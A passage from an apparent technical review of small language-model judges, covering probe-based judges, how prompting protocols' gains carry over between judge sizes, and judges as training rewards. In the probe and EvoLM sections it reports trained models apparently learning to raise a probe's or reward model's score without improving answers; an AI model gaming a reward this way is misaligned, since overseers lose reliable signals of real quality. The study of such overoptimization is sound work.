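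The 1.7B probe may also have scored answers too highly. Its average reward in that sample was 0.91, while GPT-4o's average for the trained model on new questions was 0.64. The gap was smaller when written verdicts were the reward, 0.71 against 0.59. The samples are small and the questions differ, but the larger gap for the probe is consistent with the model having partly learned to raise the probe's score without improving its answers. Some of the improvement was real, since members of the research team preferred the trained model's answers in 72 of 100 blind comparisons and the untrained model's in 6. The team didn't compare the probe-trained model with the one trained on written verdicts.

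The rubric probe transferred much better than INSPECTOR's. When trained only on science questions, it scored 71.8 on medical questions, compared with 78.2 for a probe trained on medicine. The medical probe scored 70.2 on science questions, compared with 75.4 for the science probe. One likely reason is that every prompt states a specific criterion, so the probe can learn what a met criterion looks like in general. The rubric probe also had far more training labels.

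Changing who wrote the answers lowered scores more. The original science test had two answers per question, a reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models, the 1.7B probe's score fell from 83.5 to 74.1. The score for written verdicts also fell, from 44.3 to 39.4, so the new set was somewhat harder, but the probe's score fell about twice as much. The probe may have learned to recognize the two original sources.

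### Probes on adversarial pairs

INSPECTOR and the rubric probe have no published results on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but two other projects have tested probes on such pairs. Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and then tested them on the adversarial ones. The probes' scores fell, but in every subset except one they fell much less than the scores of prompted verdicts. The main results are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the researchers report the same pattern at other sizes.

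Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models, 30 of them small, using human labels. They give averages for all 50 and not for the small ones separately:

| Test set | Length alone | Verdict, both orders combined | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
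| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

The jump from 45.6% to 84.6% is large, but these probes learned from other adversarial pairs, and a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers gets 80% on such pairs. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So there is some signal beyond those features, but far less than the 84.6% figure suggests.

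Even 68.6% may overstate how much the models represent about quality. The nine features include length, position and formatting, but not a confident tone. On a test where the more appealing answer usually loses, a probe could score well by detecting which answer is more appealing and choosing the other. That rule would fail on ordinary pairs, and the probes did transfer badly. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on seven of their eight benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, it beat the judges' own verdicts in only one of the eight cases.

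On JudgeBench, where the answers match in length and style, the probe didn't improve accuracy. If a model can't work out which answer is correct, we shouldn't expect its activations to contain that information.

### Labels and missing reasons

A probe needs few labels. The 1.7B rubric probe scored 76.7 on science with 50 training questions and 83.4 with 1,000. For the training reward, Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 to have GPT-4o label 500 answers. The evidence is mixed on whether a probe makes better use of labels than fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues found that probes beat fine-tuning with the same data, but when Mukherjee and Sitaram gave both methods 256 human labels from LLMBar-Adversarial, a light form of fine-tuning reached 88.1% and the probe 77.4%.

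INSPECTOR and the rubric probe were trained on inexpensive labels from larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, so they learned to imitate those models' judgments. How much this matters depends on how well the larger model judges answers. A human who checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions on PointRubric agreed with 90.9% of them by weight. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-5 matched GPT-4o's labels with an F1 of 85.3, about the same as the small probes scored on science. The probes may therefore have learned some of GPT-4o's own tendencies as well as the grading standards it applied.

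Only one test compared rubric scoring with human scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram used two sets of answers in Indian languages, with 80 scores each, and found no real correlation between the human scores and either the models' written scores or the probes' scores. Since the written scores failed too, the task may have been too hard for these models.

A probe also gives no reasons for its judgments. A small judge's written reasons are often flawed, but a reader can check them. Scoring each criterion separately helps, because it shows which requirements the probe marked as unmet. In one physics problem, the criterion required a wavefunction that decays exponentially on both sides of a point. The answer gave one, but the probe marked the criterion as unmet, and its only output was a probability, which didn't explain the error.

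## Whether gains carry over between judge sizes

Researchers often develop a prompt or training method on one model, and other people then use it with another. Whether the benefit survives the move is really three questions. Let A(p, j) be the accuracy of judge j with protocol p. The gain over the base protocol is

g(p, j) = A(p, j) − A(base, j)

The sign of a gain carries over if a protocol that helps one judge also helps the other. Its size carries over if the protocol adds about as many points for both judges, or removes about the same share of errors, calculated as g(p, j) / (100% − A(base, j)). Its rank carries over if the protocols come out in the same order for both judges. The sign can carry over without the rank, since every protocol might help both judges while the best one for the first judge is the worst for the second.

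### Twelve protocols at three levels of accuracy

In their appendix, Shi and colleagues give average results for the six judges with up to nine billion parameters, for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B together, and for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the last column below shows a more accurate judge but not necessarily a larger one. The first row gives accuracy over the five test sets, and the other rows give the change from that accuracy in percentage points.

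| Protocol | Up to 9B | 70B and 72B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base protocol (accuracy) | 67.9% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| RefEval | +9.2 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| RefMatch | +6.7 | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| RefMatch with chain of thought | +5.6 | +0.8 | −2.9 |
| HREF's prompt with a reference | +3.9 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Base rules plus a reference | +3.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| PREPAIR | +2.7 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| RefEval's rules without a reference | +2.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
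| Self-written criteria and reference | +2.1 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Reference supplied, no guidance | +1.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HREF's plain prompt | +1.4 | −3.2 | −3.7 |
| Self-written reference | +0.6 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Chain of thought | −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.9 |

Whether a protocol helps or hurts carries over fairly well from the small judges to the large pair. Of the eleven protocols that helped the small judges, nine also helped the pair, but only two helped GPT-4o. A developer who tested only on GPT-4o would have discarded nine protocols that help small judges.

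The gains carry over poorly to larger judges. RefEval added more than three times as many points for the small judges as for the large pair. This is partly because a judge that is right 87% of the time has less room to improve, but the share of errors removed also falls, from about 29% for the small judges to 14% for the large pair and 5% for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining errors may reflect labels that no judge could predict, but if the highest possible average were 95%, the share would still fall, from 34% to 20% and 9%.

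GPT-4o wrote the references, so the small judges got help from a much stronger model, while GPT-4o only got its own answers back. This is why the GPT-4o column shows identical results for self-written and supplied references. The shrinking gain may therefore depend less on the judge's size than on how much better the reference writer is than the judge. The RefMatch results fit this explanation, because similarity to the reference is a good substitute for a weak judge's opinion but a poor one for GPT-4o's.

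GPT-4o's gain of 0.7 points is too small to trust. The appendix lists GPT-4o's RefEval accuracy on the adversarial pairs as 88.9% in one place and 86.8% in another. The lower figure would reduce the overall gain to 0.3 points.

The size of the small judges' gain is also uncertain. The paper's group averages differ by up to about 2.5 points from averages calculated from its results for individual judges, for reasons not given in the paper. By the individual results, RefEval's gain was 11.8 points for the small judges and 3.0 for the large pair. The small judges still gain more, but more of their gain comes from the prompt's rules and less from the reference. The rules alone provided 6.6 of the 11.8 points, compared with 2.6 of 9.2 by the group averages.

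The gains decline similarly in pointwise scoring. RefEval raised the accuracy of the 11 open judges by 5.8 points, removing 18% of their errors. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 81.7%, removing about 9% of their errors.

### What happens to the ranking

RefEval comes first in all three columns, but the order below it changes. Across 13 protocols, including the base protocol, the rank correlation is about 0.38 between the small judges and the large pair, and about zero between the small judges and GPT-4o. With only 13 protocols, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so 0.38 is compatible with no relationship.

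Even when the correlation is weak, a protocol chosen by testing on a larger judge can work almost as well on small judges as their best one. Among protocols that need no outside references, PREPAIR is the best for small judges, at 70.6%. A developer who tested on the 70-billion-parameter pair would choose self-written criteria with a self-written reference, which gives the small judges 70.0%. Testing on GPT-4o would lead to the base protocol, which gives them 67.9%. A large open model is therefore a tolerable substitute for small judges here, even though it gets much of the protocol order wrong, but a frontier model isn't.

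The averages also hide a good deal of consistency within each test set:

| Protocol and judges | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefEval, up to 9B | +5.0 | +15.9 | +4.1 | +4.5 | +16.2 |
| RefEval, 70B and 72B | +1.0 | +7.8 | −2.9 | +2.9 | +4.3 |
| RefEval, GPT-4o | 0.0 | +4.4 | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| PREPAIR, up to 9B | −1.1 | +11.0 | −2.0 | −2.4 | +7.9 |
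| PREPAIR, 70B and 72B | +2.8 | +9.2 | −3.9 | +0.1 | −2.8 |
| PREPAIR, GPT-4o | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| HREF's plain prompt, up to 9B | +2.2 | −7.6 | +2.2 | +0.4 | +9.8 |
| HREF's plain prompt, 70B and 72B | −2.0 | −13.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| HREF's plain prompt, GPT-4o | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −5.4 |

PREPAIR helped every group on the adversarial pairs and hurt every group on MT-Bench. HREF's plain prompt hurt every group on the adversarial pairs. The prompt's average change is positive for small judges only because it gained almost ten points on HREF, the benchmark it was written for. The base protocol works badly for small judges on that benchmark (64.6%, against 83.5% for the large pair), so most other prompts improve on it there.

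The kind of answer pair matters at least as much as the size of the judge for predicting whether a prompt will help. It also affects how closely the small judges agree with the two large judges on the ranking of protocols. The rank correlation is 0.77 on the adversarial pairs alone, 0.41 on InstruSum, about 0.26 on both the Natural set and HREF, and close to zero on MT-Bench. Noise must explain part of this difference, because the large judges' results range over 23 points on the adversarial set but only 4 on MT-Bench, where chance differences on 200 pairs can easily reorder the protocols.

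### Size or starting accuracy

The results for individual judges suggest that size is mostly a proxy for how accurate a judge already is:

| Judge | Base protocol | RefEval's rules, no reference | RefEval | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +14.4 |
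| GLM-4-9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +7.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +7.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +3.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.7 |

Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B start at about the same accuracy and gain about the same amount. Across the 11 judges, the gain correlates more strongly with base accuracy (rank correlation of −0.95) than with the number of parameters (about −0.6).

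Noise somewhat inflates the first of those correlations. If a judge's base score is too low by chance, its gain will be too high, so noise alone produces a negative correlation. But noise can't explain most of this one, because RefEval brings weak judges closer to strong ones by much more than the error in the scores. Base scores span 38 points and RefEval scores only 16, while each score has a 95% interval of about two points either way.

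Some of Mistral-7B's gain may come from fixing a problem in the later runs with the base protocol, because the model scored far higher with that protocol when Liu and colleagues tested it. If something in the later runs kept the model from giving usable verdicts, a prompt that fixed the problem would raise its score without improving its judgment.

The table also shows exceptions. For Mistral-Nemo and Gemma-2-27B, adding the extra rules without a reference lowered accuracy by about two points. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the rules raised accuracy, but adding the reference then lowered it slightly. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' statement that RefEval significantly improved on the prompts without references for every judge.

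### Whether weaker models gain more from better protocols

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier with 25 open models. For each model they took the largest improvement that any of 14 protocols produced over the base protocol:

best gain = max over p of A(p, j) − A(base, j)

This gain had a correlation of −0.455 with base accuracy, and they concluded that less capable models are more likely to benefit from a suitable protocol. Mistral-7B-v0.3 gained the most, 9.4 points, while Llama-3.1-405B gained 3.2. Not all small judges fit this pattern, though. Yi-1.5-9B gained 2.5 points, the least of all 25 models, and GLM-4-9B gained 5.2, the same as Qwen-2.5-72B.

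The measure has a serious flaw: it uses the same labels to choose the best protocol and to report that protocol's accuracy. It even chooses a separate protocol for each of the four test sets. For Llama-3.1-405B, the best protocol was reconciling both orders on the Natural set, GPT-4o's reference on the adversarial set and PREPAIR on InstruSum.

Consider how much a judge would appear to gain if it guessed every verdict at random under every protocol. Its accuracy on n pairs, each judged in both orders, has a standard error of

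√(0.25 / 2n)

which is 3.5 points for the 100 Natural pairs and 1.7 for the 411 InstruSum pairs. The best of 14 independent results lies on average 1.7 standard errors above the true value. Choosing the best protocol on each set would therefore show an average gain of about 4 points for a judge with no ability at all. Gemma-2B, which scored 49.6% with the base protocol, gained 3.6. Luck adds less for a strong judge, whose accuracy varies less by chance and whose verdicts under different protocols mostly agree.

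Comparing each model's base accuracy with its average over all 15 protocols tests the claim without selecting only the best protocols. The ten small judges lost an average of 0.7 points and the 15 larger models lost 0.9, so size made practically no difference. The two best small judges, GLM-4-9B and Yi-1.5-9B, lost the most of all 25 models, at 3.9 and 3.8 points.

A negative correlation with base accuracy remains (−0.37), but it comes mostly from five models with base accuracies below 55%. Among the other 20, the correlation is −0.03. The five are already close to guessing, so a bad protocol can't lower their accuracy much. These data therefore don't show that an arbitrary new protocol will help a weak judge more than a strong one. The right protocol still might, and RefEval is better evidence on that question because it applies one fixed prompt to every judge.

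Liu and colleagues also compared the protocols' rankings on the ten strongest and ten weakest models, and found a correlation of 0.807, far above the 0.38 from the later data. Differences between the two sets of protocols probably explain much of the gap. The earlier set includes debates and comparisons by aspect, which do badly with most models and so raise the correlation. The later set consists mostly of prompts that help small judges.

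The "weak" group also represents good small judges poorly. It includes Llama-2-70B and three 13-billion-parameter models, and several of its small models perform close to chance. The four best small judges (GLM-4-9B, Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B) are in neither group.

Even so, PREPAIR stood out for the weaker models, while self-written criteria with a self-written reference worked better for the stronger ones. When each protocol is paired with its best model on each test set, PREPAIR drops from first place to seventh, and a self-written reference beats the base protocol by 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 on average over all models. This difference is plausible, because a judge's own answer is not a very useful guide unless the judge can answer the instruction well. In the later data, too, a self-written reference added more for the 70-billion-parameter pair than for the small judges.

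### Rubrics and finer judgments on research reports

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from a different kind of task against the idea that weak judges have the most to gain. It tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a long report. The researchers started from real runs and had a language model introduce one specific error, such as an invented finding or a search that repeats an earlier one. Two annotators checked that each altered version contained the intended error. The judge scores the original and the altered version separately, and is right only if it scores the original higher.

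Equal scores count as wrong, so a judge that scores at random gets less than 50%, and one that gives every answer a 4 out of 5 gets 0%.

The researchers varied two parts of the protocol. The judge scored either the whole run or report, or just one step or passage. It also gave either one overall score or several scores under a rubric, which they averaged. Only one of the four judges in this comparison is small:

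| Judge | Whole run | Whole run, rubric | One step | One step, rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |

| Judge | Whole report | Whole report, rubric | One passage | One passage, rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
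| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Judging a small piece at a time helped in all 16 comparisons. The average gain was 19 points for Qwen3-8B, 21 for Qwen3-32B, 18 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the clearest case of a gain that stays positive and roughly the same size across very different judges. Users would probably see a smaller gain, because the piece shown to the judge in these tests contained the planted error. A user who didn't know where the error was would have to score every step and would get false alarms on some of the correct ones.

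Rubrics helped less consistently across judges. On reports, they raised the accuracy of all four judges, by an average of 6 points for Qwen3-8B, 16 for Qwen3-32B, 13 for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Gemini. On the research steps, they lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy in both settings, though with 140 pairs both drops could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B lost 13 points when it judged single steps. The researchers suggest that a rubric turns one decision into several harder ones, which a weak judge handles badly. They similarly report that chain of thought added to the benefit of rubrics mainly for the stronger judges, and mainly on reports.

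Part of the rubrics' benefit may come from fewer ties between the two versions, since an average of several scores can take more values than a single score from 1 to 5. This wouldn't explain why the stronger judges gained more, unless they were also better at changing the right score when they noticed the error.

These results can fit with RefEval's because the added texts differ in what they give the judge. A reference from GPT-4o contains information that a small judge may lack, whereas a rubric and a request for reasoning give the judge more work without supplying any answers. This isn't a firm rule, since when Laddha and colleagues supplied an answer key, longer reasoning helped mainly the judges whose quick verdicts were poor.

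### The same training at two sizes

Training can also do more for the larger judge. Xu and colleagues also applied VERA, their method for updating a judge, to Qwen3-14B, using the same data as for Qwen3-8B. The table shows both judges before and after it:

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 56.1% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
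| MT-Bench votes | 64.4% | 66.7% | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Auto-J's test | 58.9% | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| JudgeBench | 56.5% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 62.1% |

Both judges improved on every test, and the 14-billion-parameter judge improved more each time, although on JudgeBench the differences are within the variation between training runs. On the adversarial pairs, the larger judge gained 15 points and the smaller one 9. Room for improvement can't explain this gap, because the two judges started almost level on the first two tests.

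The larger judge's extra gain may come partly from extra training, because the 14-billion-parameter version was retrained on 7,760 saved examples and the smaller one on 3,880. On the private Amazon task, the smaller judge gained more. The share of critical cases found rose from 65.7% to 72.7% at eight billion parameters and from 70.7% to 75.8% at 14 billion. Out of 99 such cases, the smaller judge found seven more than before and the larger one five more, which is no real difference.

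VERA's reliability score, which is read from the judge's activations, shows the more familiar pattern of a smaller gain in a larger judge. In the untrained 8B judge, the score ranked a right verdict on MT-Bench above a wrong one 71.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the judge's output probability. In the 14B judge, the figures were 74.4% and 71.0%. The gain was smaller because the larger judge's output probability was already more informative.

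Xu and colleagues also tried changing only the prompts and the number of calls, including panels that combine several calls. On MT-Bench, these changes did not consistently improve both the accuracy of the verdicts and the usefulness of the judges' reported confidence.

### Whether one prompt is enough to rank judges

Anyone choosing a judge also needs to know whether a different prompt would change how the judges rank. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect (a rank correlation of 0.983), and this holds for small judges as well. All ten small judges, from GLM-4-9B down to Gemma-2B, rank in exactly the same order with the base protocol as on average over 15 protocols.

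In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report instead that using several prompts affects the rankings. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. For each pair, people chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, three of them small, gave verdicts under three prompts that differ in wording and output format. For their other tests, the researchers then chose by vote one prompt for French and Hindi and another for the remaining five languages.

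The two findings can both be true. Averaging over 15 protocols smooths out the quirks of each, so one good prompt can closely match the average even if two particular prompts disagree. The 25 models also ranged from chance level to 84% accuracy, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easy to reach, even though judges with similar accuracy can still change order in the ranking.

Unreadable replies are another likely cause, especially for small judges. In the main test, the researchers' software could read 73% of the verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B, 74% from Llama-3.1-8B and 63% from Phi-4-mini. For most of the larger judges the share was above 95%, though for Qwen2.5-72B it was 88%. Unreadable verdicts count as errors, so a prompt with an easier format could raise a small judge's score by many points without improving its judgment.

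Formatting errors explain only part of the small models' low accuracy. Overall accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-7B, 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and 26% for Phi-4-mini. Counting only readable verdicts raises these figures to roughly 43%, 37% and 41%, still below the 48% that a program would score by always declaring a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 69%.

When the prompt asked for written reasons, all twelve judges agreed less with people if they judged each criterion in a separate call than if they judged all five together. Without written reasons, separating the criteria made little difference on average. In the research-agent tests, splitting the text into smaller pieces worked better. These results don't conflict, because splitting the text is different from separating the criteria, but "break the task into parts" is too vague a recommendation to carry from one setting to another.

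### From accurate verdicts to a better trained model

The last kind of transfer is from a judge's accuracy to its usefulness in training another model. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a frozen Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. The larger model answers questions and writes a rubric for each question, and the smaller model scores the answers against the rubrics.

The model also learns to write rubrics that this judge can use. For a question q, let a⁺ be an answer that should be better and a⁻ one that should be worse, for instance because an earlier version of the same model wrote it. A rubric r then earns the reward

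R = 0.7 × [J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)] + 0.3 × F

J is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not. The best rubrics break an evaluation into small checks and state the values to look for, so the 1.7-billion-parameter judge has to do little more than match the answer against those values.

For comparison, they trained the same model with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters. It picked the right answer in 86.4% of cases on RewardBench 2 and 80.8% on JudgeBench, the best results on both. The model trained with it was nevertheless the weakest:

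| Source of the reward | Average over 12 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| 1.7B judge, learned rubrics | 69.3% |
| 1.7B judge, rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B | 67.5% |
| 1.7B judge, rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1 | 66.7% |
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 59.7% |

Most of the gap doesn't depend on the new training method, since the small judge beat the reward model by at least seven points even with rubrics from an untrained writer. Rubrics from the stronger GPT-4.1 did no better than those from Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result to overoptimization, in which the trained model learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

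Skywork-RM-V2 isn't a larger version of the same judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it shows that a judge can be more accurate on fixed pairs and still give a worse training signal. Xie and colleagues found the same when their most accurate probe gave the worst reward. Someone choosing a small judge for training would learn more from a short trial run with each candidate than from a difference of a few points on a benchmark.
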